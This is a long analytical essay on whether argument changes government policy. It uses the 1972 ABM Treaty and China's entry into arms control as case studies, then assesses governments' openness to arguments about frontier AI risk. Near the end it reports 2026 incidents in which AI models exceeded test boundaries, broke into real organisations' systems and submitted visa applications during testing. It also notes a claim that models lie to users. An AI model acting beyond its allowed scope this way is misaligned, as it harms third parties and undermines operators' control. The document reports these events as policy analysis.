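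Large datasets can also help, because they include unremarkable decisions as well as notable ones. *Why international organizations commit*, by Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues, analyses policy decisions by international organisations from 1980 to 2015, and distinguishes deep commitments to norms such as gender equality and sustainable development from shallow recognition of them. An earlier version (2018) found that organisations were more likely to adopt such norms when their members already supported liberal ideals at home, when the organisations shared members with other organisations, and when they gave more authority to their staff and more access to campaign groups.

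The study can show where norms spread, but not how often argument was the cause. The finding about staff and campaigners is what we would expect if they persuaded governments, but governments that already sympathise with campaigners are also more likely to let them in, and campaigners can embarrass governments as well as convince them. The influence of members' domestic commitments also suggests that many organisations adopt a norm because member governments were already committed to it at home.

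Using software to sort thousands of speeches into arguing and bargaining would not show how often argument changes outcomes either. Ulbert and colleagues concluded that counting each kind of statement does not measure its effect, since one good argument may change a position after fifty others have failed to.

The choice of cases may also hide some persuasion. If experts from several countries convince each other early on, for example about a technical standard, their governments may have no dispute left to negotiate, and scholars are unlikely to study a case with nothing surprising to explain. So the existing studies probably exaggerate how often argument succeeds in major treaty negotiations, but they may underestimate how often it succeeds on subjects that get little attention.

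## Have military rivals ever persuaded each other?

Most studies of persuasion concern allies, or subjects such as child labour that hardly affect the balance of military power. Rivals are a harder test, because each has reason to suspect that the other is arguing only to weaken it. Under Walsh's theory, rivals can still persuade each other when they share an interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in avoiding nuclear war. The best candidate for such persuasion is their 1972 agreement to give up nearly all defences against each other's long-range missiles.

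### Why a shield might be dangerous

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system fires interceptors at incoming warheads. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American scientists and strategists came to think that such systems could make both sides less safe, even though interceptors seem harmless because they can't destroy a city.

Suppose each side thinks it can deter an attack if 200 of its warheads would get through in retaliation. If one side builds interceptors that might stop 100, the other will want to be able to launch 300. Its planners dare not assume that the interceptors will fail, so they add 100 warheads even if the interceptors would really stop only 20. In a war, 280 warheads would then hit the country with the interceptors, instead of 200. If a warhead is also cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop it, the defender can't solve the problem by building more interceptors.

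A missile shield is also most useful to the side that strikes first. A hundred interceptors can do little against 1,000 warheads, but they might stop the 100 left after a surprise attack has destroyed the other 900. In a crisis, both sides would therefore have more reason to fear waiting.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces this reasoning to an American epistemic community, in Haas's sense of a group of experts who share a view of a problem and a policy. The community was made up of several factions with common opponents. One member, Jerome Wiesner, had directed the staff of a government study whose conclusions convinced him that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war. In Adler's account, the American government adopted the community's theory as the basis for negotiations, the theory spread to the Soviet Union, and the ABM Treaty put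 it into practice.

These experts could at least reach their own president. A White House memorandum, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967*, lists Wiesner and three other members of Eisenhower's original science advisory committee among those who discussed ABMs with Lyndon Johnson. The military chiefs wanted to build a defence against a Soviet attack, but one of the scientists, Herbert York, later recalled that they all said no when Johnson asked whether it would work.

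### From Pugwash to Glassboro

American and Soviet scientists had been meeting at the Pugwash conferences since 1957. The Soviet participants were not independent. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, cites Communist Party files in which the head of the Soviet Academy of Sciences asks the party's Central Committee for approval to send a delegation.

At the January 1964 Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defences. That same month William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, made a similar case to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over lunch. According to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), Foster suggested that both countries give up large anti-ballistic missile systems, which he thought would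 cost at least $15–20 billion. But the Soviet Union had already begun building a system around Moscow. In October a Soviet general, Nikolai Talensky, published a defence of such systems. He argued that it is better for a country to rely on its own defences than on its enemy's goodwill, which is a reasonable position for anyone who doubts the enemy's intentions.

A smaller group, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, continued the discussion. Richard Garwin, a physicist in the group, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty chaired it and that it sometimes met at the Soviet Academy. Its participants could return to the same question over several meetings, which ministers rarely have time to do.

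British ministers raised missile defence with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in London in February 1967. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) gives his reply second-hand, from an American official's notes on the British record. Kosygin said he fully understood that defences on one side encourage the other to build more missiles. He was shocked by the American point that offensive weapons were cheaper, and asked what sort of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He also expected governments to put any money saved on ABMs into offensive missiles, and wanted a programme to abolish nuclear weapons altogether. But he said he did not want to develop ABM systems, because they were very costly, and that his government had made no final decision.

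Johnson met Kosygin that June in Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch on the 23rd, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused", and Time's *Foreign Relations* reported that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave the usual answer that his country needed protection from American missiles. Kosygin told Johnson that offensive weapons caused far more of the world's tension than ABMs did. Benjamin Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary of the exchanges, says Kosygin was still complaining about McNamara's "commercial approach".

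A government history in the Reagan Library heads its account of the Glassboro discussions "Talking Past One Another", which is only partly right, because Kosygin had understood the argument months earlier and sensibly worried that money saved by banning only defences would go into offensive missiles. McNamara answered this objection at lunch by proposing limits on both. Two days later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin still objected to talks about "defensive systems only", and Johnson repeated that he meant both. Kosygin then said he saw little prospect of progress while the war in Vietnam continued and the Middle East remained unsettled. Johnson kept asking when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives, but Kosygin would not name a date. If his colleagues in Moscow had not yet decided what they wanted, no explanation of deterrence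 could have got him to name one.

### The Soviet shift

At least one Soviet insider already agreed with McNamara. In July 1967 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the party leadership urging it to accept the American proposal for a moratorium on ABMs. He also asked to publish an article on the subject, but the leadership refused.

In September McNamara announced that the United States would build a light ABM system, Sentinel, which he said was meant to defend against a possible Chinese attack. In the same speech he argued that a heavy system against the Soviet Union would only speed up the arms race. So the American scientists had only partly persuaded their own government when it tried to persuade the Soviet government.

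On 27 June 1968 Gromyko told the Soviet parliament that his government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969. By then Soviet delegates were themselves warning that missile defences could fuel the arms race, and they later pressed for a treaty on defences alone, which Kosygin had objected to at Glassboro.

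The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one near a field of missiles. Neither country wanted both. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviets had no interest in defending missiles, and Congress would not pay for a site in Washington. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each.

### Argument, cost or leverage?

The Soviet government changed its justification along with its position, as Deitelhoff's test for persuasion requires. *Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista 1999) attributes much of this change to networks of scientists who carried arguments into the Soviet system. In an earlier article, Evangelista planned to test this by comparing issues on which such networks were active with issues on which they were not, and periods when Soviet policy was open to change with periods when it wasn't. That is a better design than looking only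 at a success, but he still has to show that the arguments had an effect separate from several other things that happened in the same years.

Cost is one other possible explanation for the Soviet change of position on ABMs. Kosygin complained about the expense while he was still defending them in principle. Technical failure is another. Soviet engineers finished 64 launchers around Moscow, well short of the original plan, and had no good defense against American missiles that could each release several warheads at separate targets. Sakharov's secret work kept him away from Pugwash, so he probably reached his view largely from Soviet calculations. If Soviet designers learned from their own tests that a shield would fail, American physicists may have told them little that was new.

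Cost and failure explain why the Soviet government might stop building its shield, but it could have done that without a treaty. It needed a treaty only to stop the Americans. It may have wanted to stop them because it believed any large shield would provoke an arms race, as the scientists argued, or because it expected the American shield to be better than its own.

The second possibility is that the Soviet Union was responding to leverage from the American ABM programme, which American officials called a bargaining chip. On 24 June 1968 the Senate defeated an attempt to delay Sentinel, and Gromyko made his announcement three days later. The Soviet leadership can hardly have reversed a major policy in three days, but it had known about Sentinel for nine months. Leverage also explains why Soviet negotiators later wanted to limit defences first, because the Americans were ahead in them. The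 Soviet Union was catching up in long-range missiles, so a freeze on those was becoming less of a disadvantage to it.

Later behaviour only partly helps in choosing between these explanations. A government that believed the scientists' argument should have needed fewer warheads once the other side had no shield, but both countries added thousands in the decade after the treaty. The Soviet Union also kept its Moscow system and built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which it admitted in 1989 had violated the treaty. But it defended the treaty strongly when Ronald Reagan proposed a space-based shield in 1983, as it would have done whether it believed the argument or feared American technology.

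The Americans did not all support the treaty for the same reasons either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the treaty's creators and supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage at once. So the treaty probably did not reflect what Ulbert and colleagues call a reasoned consensus. Shared terms can also hide disagreement. In the later talks on reducing long-range nuclear weapons, both superpowers appealed to "strategic stability" but disagreed about what it required, as Cameron shows in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025). He concludes that the treaty of 1991 did not reconcile their views, and that the American version won.

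Argument probably changed how some Soviet scientists and officials thought about missile defence, and it gave the two governments a shared explanation of what a treaty would be for. Cost and the American programme gave Soviet leaders reasons to want a treaty. Nobody has shown that the treaty would have failed without the scientists, or that Soviet leaders would have agreed to this bargain without the scientists' explanation of why it made sense.

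The belief that changed was also about means. Kosygin wanted Soviet cities to survive, and so did the officials who signed the treaty, but those officials had come to think, or at least to say, that interceptors were a poor way to protect them.

### China learns arms control

China is a test case involving many more meetings. Before 1980, its diplomats had almost no experience of arms control talks, and its government saw most such talks as a way for the superpowers to keep other countries weak. *Social States* (Johnston, 2007) follows Chinese diplomats over the next two decades in four settings: the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the negotiations on a nuclear test ban, a convention on especially harmful conventional weapons, and the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Asian and Pacific governments discuss security.

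He asked whether China accepted limits on its own power without a payment, a threat or a clear gain in security. Where it did, he used interviews and official statements to look for signs of three social processes: copying, in which a newcomer adopts the group's routines to function there; social influence, in which it seeks praise and avoids shame; and persuasion.

Copying best describes China's early years in Geneva. To take part, China had to train specialists, write working papers and set up arms control offices. These people then had jobs that depended on China's continued participation, whether or not anyone believed arms control was a good idea.

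The test ban is Johnston's main evidence that concern for status influences states. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would keep China in an inferior position, but China signed in September 1996. Johnston found no reward or threat large enough to explain this, and argues that Chinese leaders did not want China to wreck a treaty most of the world supported. A sceptic could reply that China finished a last series of tests two months before signing, and so gave up less than it seemed to. China had still not ratified the treaty more than 25 years later, which fits a government that wanted credit for signing better than one that had come to believe in the ban. Johnston also finds that concern for image mattered in China's acceptance of tighter rules on land mines.

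Johnston finds persuasion mainly in the ASEAN Regional Forum, which began in 1994, works by consensus and cannot punish anyone. In *Socialization in International Institutions* (2003), he explains that its organisers hoped familiarity, consultation and patient argument would build habits of cooperation. Chinese officials at first feared that other members would use the forum to interfere in China's territorial disputes. Within about three years, the Chinese officials who dealt with the forum were speaking of "common security", the idea that a country cannot make itself safe by making its neighbours feel threatened. In March 1997, China hosted one of the forum's meetings on confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information about military exercises.

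*An Emerging China's Emerging Grand Strategy* (Goldstein 2003), which draws on interviews with Chinese analysts in the same period, describes more calculating motives. Many of the analysts said that China had begun to take foreign fears of its rise seriously. Taking part in regional meetings could calm those fears and give China some say over the agenda. Goldstein also cites the Japanese scholar Masashi Nishihara, who thought China became active because it had decided it could pursue its interests better from inside. Chinese leaders also used the new language to criticise American alliances. In 1998 the defence minister told his American counterpart that strengthening military alliances did not help to maintain peace.

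Those uses don't prove that the officials were insincere, since people who believe in common security would also dislike alliances. But officials who didn't believe in it also had reason to use the language, so the spread of that language is poor evidence of belief. Johnston's interviews are better evidence, though they come from a small number of people. The political scientist Amitav Acharya is more confident than Goldstein. He thinks that regional institutions led China, India and Vietnam to internalise the institutions' norms.

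### From a persuaded delegate to a changed state

Rosemary Foot, reviewing *Social States*, points out that it is about the individuals and groups who work within institutions, not the socialisation of states. A delegate who changes his mind in Geneva may struggle to persuade his own government, because people at home can suspect he has spent too long with foreigners.

Most Chinese officials who favoured the regional forum worked in the foreign ministry. Goldstein cites interviews by Thomas Christensen suggesting that the military strongly disdained foreign ministry officials. Some of Goldstein's own interviewees recommended unofficial meetings of scholars because these let China explore options that powerful officials distrusted. Foreign contacts could give these diplomats and scholars arguments but could not give them authority over the navy.

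The number of people a convert has to win over depends on the political system. If each office whose consent he needs has an even chance of agreeing, independently of the others, he succeeds half the time when he needs only the ruler and one time in sixteen when he needs four offices. But a policy that needs only the ruler's consent is also easier to reverse, because a new ruler can undo it alone, while an opponent in the other system may have to win over four offices.

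Soviet policy on missile defence fits this fairly well. In 1967 the leadership ignored Sakharov's advice on it. He later spent nearly seven years in internal exile before Mikhail Gorbachev let him return to Moscow. Gorbachev was then refusing to make deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan accepted limits on his space-based missile shield. Sakharov argued in public that the shield would never have much military value, so the Soviet Union should make the cuts anyway. According to Physics Today, the leadership endorsed that view two weeks later. Sakharov may not have caused the change. Other Soviet scientists had studied the American shield since 1983, and Gorbachev badly wanted to spend less on weapons. But because only a few people decided Soviet policy, it could change that quickly once they wanted it to.

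Evangelista found that the reverse also held. As Soviet politics opened up after 1989, foreign and Soviet campaigners for disarmament could argue more freely but got fewer of their policies adopted. Under the old system, it had been hard to reach the leadership, but those who did could have a lot of influence. The Ukrainian officials Checkel studied benefited from a similar concentration of power.

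The American side of the ABM case shows that a slower system can also abandon an argument it once accepted. McNamara left office early in 1968, before the talks he had asked for began. Congress later refused to pay for a shield around Washington, but many conservatives never accepted the case against missile defence. In 2002 George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty. Russia objected, though its leaders had once needed convincing that missile defences should be limited.

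The Chinese officials who had been persuaded of common security may have met the same fate, even though China's political system did not change. At the regional forum's 2010 meeting in Hanoi, after other governments raised disputes in the South China Sea, the Chinese foreign minister was widely reported to have told his hosts that China was a big country and the others were small. Either he had not been persuaded of common security or he did not feel bound by it at that meeting.

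### Which conditions held?

Checkel's five conditions were present to very different degrees in the scientists' meetings, at Glassboro and in the regional forum.

| Condition | Scientists' meetings, 1960s | Glassboro, 1967 | ASEAN Regional Forum, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or uncertain issue | Yes | Yes | Yes, for China |
| Listener with few settled beliefs | Partly: experts on weapons, less used to American deterrence theory | No: Kosygin had heard the argument and had replies | Largely |
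| Speaker from a group the listener belongs to or wants to join | Yes, as fellow scientists | No: the speaker ran the rival's armed forces | Partly, as Asian neighbours |
| Reasoning, not lecturing | Mostly | Hardly: a presentation over lunch | Yes |
| Private and little politicised | Private, but under party supervision | No: a summit during the Vietnam war | Mostly |

The pattern supports Checkel, since the plausible cases of persuasion are in the columns where more of his conditions held. But the conditions again occurred together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The entry on group membership is the most interesting because Soviet and American physicists belonged to opposing states but shared a profession and its methods for checking claims about interceptors. That gave them some of the shared background that critics of Habermas thought diplomats lacked.

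The scientists lacked the power to change policy, which none of the five conditions covers. Kosygin was far closer to that power, but he had come to Glassboro without a decision from his colleagues. Chinese officials seem to have been persuaded where they had the least to give up, in a forum that could not limit weapons. On nuclear tests, where China had more to lose, Johnston himself thinks concern for status mattered more than persuasion.

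## Is frontier AI risk still new and uncertain for governments?

Checkel's first two conditions suggest that arguments about frontier AI risk should be more persuasive if officials are still unsure what to think. Kosygin, by contrast, had heard the case against missile defences before he went to Glassboro, and he arrived with replies. AI technology changes every few months, so nobody can have decades of experience with it. But officials do have long-standing views on China, economic growth and national independence, and they may use these to decide what to do about AI before anyone explains the risk.

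### When governments took up the risk

Governments knew of concerns about advanced AI well before they did much about them. In October 2016 a report by Barack Obama's White House discussed superintelligent AI and concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. Britain's national AI strategy of 2021 said the government took the long-term risk seriously. Most of the government institutions that work on these risks date from 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Britain and the United States both announced institutes in 2023 to test the most capable models.

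After three years on the international agenda, AI risk is still new compared with some issues, which spend two decades or more there before governments agree on a treaty. But governments have quickly built a bureaucracy for it. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre among the bodies that issued it. In the United States, the Commerce Department, a White House task force and committees of Congress all work on the subject. Since August 2025, EU law has imposed duties on companies that make the most capable models.

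An official can work in such a body and still be unsure about the risk. There seems to be no published survey of how confident officials are about it, like the one Bosetti and colleagues gave policymakers about climate. The institutes' names are a weak clue to official views. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Both governments had apparently decided what their institutes were mainly for.

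New officials aren't always undecided either. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025, so his officials already had a policy when they took up their posts.

### What the experts disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and the public. One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

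The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast is 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039 and a one-in-four chance that it comes after 2065. These forecasts therefore don't give a minister a clear answer about whether AGI will arrive during her career. The forecasts are also for when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after many of them privately think it does. This kind of question is easy to misreport, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, its earlier account of the panel's results, for that reason.

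The experts were equally unsure how much AI would matter. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 it would rank in importance with electricity, 24% with agriculture, and 11% with the rise of humans, leaving 30% that it would matter less than electricity.

The experts have not moved quickly towards agreement as new evidence has appeared. Over nine months, their average forecast on this ten-level scale rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Of the panellists who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, although they had seen much the same news. Some of these changes may be due to carelessness, since people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Still, a government that waits a year for the experts to agree will probably find that they still disagree.

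Forecasts about the next few months are easier to check, and here the panel looks too cautious. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert 3 hours and 24 minutes. A model from Anthropic reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses such measurements to predict when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Its predicted dates are now slightly earlier than before.

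Experts disagree more deeply about whether people could lose control of AI. Prospect reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, believes advanced AI may have goals nobody can know and claims that current systems already lie to their users. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against that picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it like a separate species.

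*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a central disagreement over whether a superintelligent system would overcome whatever stands in its way. Many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics expect that it would. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the effects on society will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, if an AI system could design drugs instantly, those drugs would still have to go through clinical trials.

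They treat it as an open question whether AI will soon automate AI research, an assumption behind many forecasts of explosive progress. They see rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, and much less on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

The two sides also recommend different policies. Kokotajlo's fears are a reason to slow the development of more capable systems, while Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on making society resilient to misuse and accidents. The experts Haas studied agreed on the cause of ozone depletion and its remedy, but a government that asks for advice on AI can find well-qualified people who disagree about both the problem and what to do about it.

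### What would a government want if it knew the facts?

Even if experts agreed, what a government should want would still depend on its rivals. In a simple model, two countries each choose whether to race to build a very powerful AI system or go slowly. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 4 and the other loses 4. If both race or neither does, neither gains a lead. Any racing brings some chance of an accident in which each country loses 100. The table shows one country's average result.

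| Who races | 1% chance of an accident | 10% chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| This country only | 3 | −6 |
| The rival only | −5 | −14 |
| Both | −1 | −10 |

If the government believes the chance is 1%, it does better by racing, whatever the rival does. If an expert convinces it that the chance is 10%, it would rather go slowly, as long as the rival does too. But if the rival races, the government still loses less by racing (10 instead of 14), because going slowly would not prevent the accident. So even a convinced government may keep racing until it knows that its rival is convinced too.

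Whether a government would keep an unenforced agreement to go slowly depends as much on the value of the lead as on the danger. With a lead worth 4, it would keep the agreement if it put the chance of an accident above 4%, but a lead worth 20 would raise that threshold to 20%.

AI experts can help estimate the chance of an accident, but they have no special authority on how much a country should value being ahead of another. That value does depend partly on facts, however. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations limit the pace of change, a few months' lead in building models is worth less than most governments assume. Persuading governments that being first brings little lasting advantage might therefore encourage restraint as much as persuading them that AI is dangerous, and it would not require anyone to believe in superintelligence.

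### The beliefs that AI inherited

The American government has a definite view of the value of leading in AI. *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance in super intelligence", now the administration's preferred term for AI, and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and security benefits. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 opened with nearly the same claims, and the administration has kept them despite a summer of alarming news.

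Rivalry with China over technology also came before most official interest in frontier risk. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo in 2026 accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal frontier AI from American companies. An official who believes that accusation will look closely at the motives behind any Chinese proposal for restraint.

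Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it could lead governments and companies to cut corners on safety and avoid cooperating. In terms of the table, each side would come to expect the other to race. The claim that there is a race is also hard to disprove, because a government that speeds up in response gives its rival a good reason to do the same.

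In 2017, the Chinese government planned to make China the world's leading centre for AI innovation by 2030. But at the summit in Washington in September 2026, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China's leaders may now worry more about losing control of AI, or they may have noticed that limits help whichever country is behind. The same doubt about motives applies to Soviet support for limits on missile defences.

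Britain's inherited concerns are growth and independence. In Narayan (2026), *Artificial intelligence update*, the minister for AI reported to Parliament on AI agents that had acted beyond their operators' intentions. Before describing any danger, he said AI could bring a new era of growth and that Britain must not watch "the next technological revolution happen elsewhere". He then presented safety as a condition for seizing the opportunity. A speaker who argues that safety helps adoption is therefore appealing to something the government already wants. An argument for slowing down would have to overcome the government's belief that Britain must not miss out on AI-driven growth.

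The comparison with nuclear weapons can support either international oversight or a race to build AI first. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. But an official who remembers that the United States built the bomb first may conclude that it should do the same with AI. The comparison is also loose, because private companies build the most capable models, millions of people use them for ordinary work, and someone who steals a model can copy it easily.

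Some nuclear vocabulary has nevertheless entered relations between China and the United States. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May promoted a relationship of "strategic stability", the phrase the superpowers had disagreed over.

### Companies and armies

Governments also find it harder to change course when a lot of money depends on the present one. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on AI data centres. A government that tells these companies to slow down would risk the growth it has promised voters. AI companies have no substitute to sell, unlike DuPont in the ozone talks, but a company that already spends heavily on safety might welcome rules that make its competitors do the same.

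Company leaders also have direct access to the politicians who decide. Before the September summit, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Nvidia and Apple were likely to attend the state dinner. Such access did not guarantee results. The same group had been in Beijing in May, but the chips that the United States had licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped.

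A few days after the summit, Trump signed an executive order on the new terminology, and technology companies signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

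Armed forces are now customers too. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Planners who rely on these systems will see a limit on them as a limit on the country's defences. If Naurin is right that officials argue less freely as the stakes rise, military uses of AI should be among the hardest parts of the subject to discuss openly.

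### Did the incidents of 2026 act as a shock?

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models had gone beyond the limits of cybersecurity tests, in some cases by breaking into the systems of real organisations. Officials responded by seeking plenty of information, as Checkel would expect in a crisis, but showed little doubt about their existing beliefs.

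American politicians reacted first. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 51 House Democrats signed letters asking the two companies to explain themselves and calling for hearings. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. The subject was new, but many of them discussed it in terms of the race with China. Congressional elections were only weeks away, so they also had reasons to speak up that were unrelated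 to what they had learned from the incidents.

The White House went further in October, after a less dramatic incident. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing, none of which the department processed. The White House AI task force then required companies to report and fix security incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties. Only ten days earlier, the vice president had praised cooperation over regulation.

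The reporting mandate is the best evidence that the incidents had the effect Checkel would expect. An administration that disliked regulation decided it needed to know more and required companies to report to it. It seems to have responded because government systems were involved. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links the more active stance to those incidents, although models had broken into private companies months before. But the mandate does not suggest that officials had begun to question the AI race, because officials who wanted to win it would also want to know when their own side's systems misbehave.

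The information may also reach people who have already made up their minds. PBS News reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The centre's testers are among the American officials most likely to change their views in response to evidence. If they answer to people committed to winning, their findings may affect how the administration competes but not whether it does.

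Britain reacted more steadily. Five weeks after Narayan's statement to Parliament, the government announced plans that included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Both fit the government's existing view that security makes growth possible.

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, drew another lesson in *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), which emphasised that the models were American and called for stronger global rules. It also quoted Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, who said that a company's warning about its model's hacking abilities "conveniently serves as an ad for it". That suspicion is reasonable, but advertising was probably not the only motive. The companies were also admitting that they had broken into other people's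 systems, and a group soon sued OpenAI over one of the incidents.

The incidents were also easy to interpret in different ways. Xinhua reported that the British institute had found no evidence of real-world harm from the breaches in its own tests, and that its researchers had deliberately switched off some safety filters. An official who already worried about AI could conclude that models will do dangerous things when safeguards fail, while one who did not could conclude that the safeguards work.

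### How much of the opening is left

The main reason to think that governments can still be persuaded is that the facts keep changing. Narayan cited AI Security Institute tests in which the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks become about five times as long in a year, and the most recent models were ahead of the trend. An official who judged the danger in 2024 was judging much weaker systems. If he recognises this, he should discount most of his experience, like the veteran in a crisis.

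However, belief in a race does not go out of date in the same way. Each new capability makes the technology look more valuable, so news that should make officials reconsider the danger also gives them a stronger reason to want the lead. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails in September even as American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI.

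The opening for persuasion therefore seems to have narrowed to particular questions. Officials in Washington and London are still learning how AI agents fail, what companies should report and how to test a model safely. Few people have staked a career on the answers, and evidence can settle some of them. But officials' belief that their country should try to stay ahead is about as settled as Kosygin's belief that Soviet cities had to be defended. An argument that accepts this aim and concerns only the means has a better chance of persuading a government than an argument for giving up the aim.

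Most other governments are closer to Checkel's novices. They don't build frontier models, and many have no staff who could test one. Argument may well change their views, but that would not directly change what the American and Chinese developers do. Novices are also easy to win back. Roytburg describes Beijing courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, so a government that accepts a warning about powerful models may be offered a free one a year later.

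## Do the forums and speakers in AI diplomacy meet the conditions?

Argument could still change how officials test AI systems and handle failures, but only if they hear it from someone they believe, in a setting where they can listen. Forums for discussing AI risk across borders now range from closed meetings of scientists to a UN conference with more than 3,000 participants.

### Four forums

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) resemble the Cold War meetings of American and Soviet physicists. IDAIS brought together scientists from China and the West in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. The four-day Shanghai meeting included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists.

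Participants talk in private and then publish a statement. In Beijing they proposed "red lines", including a ban on developing systems that can autonomously copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes how governments might enforce such lines. Developers would have to show their own authorities that a system will not cross them, and countries could make access to their markets depend on meeting global standards. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, also asked states to prepare for emergencies and encourage research on verifying safety claims.

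The meetings are small and private, and the participants share a profession, all of which should help these scientists persuade each other. But many of them were publicly worried about AI before they came, so their statements are poor evidence that any sceptic changed his mind. They also have to take their conclusions to policymakers at home. Yao may be better placed than most to do this, because few people decide Chinese policy and Xi Jinping wrote to him in 2024 to praise his work.

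The second forum's members are government bodies. Ten of them, from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco and described themselves as "technical organisations". In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025) and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates.

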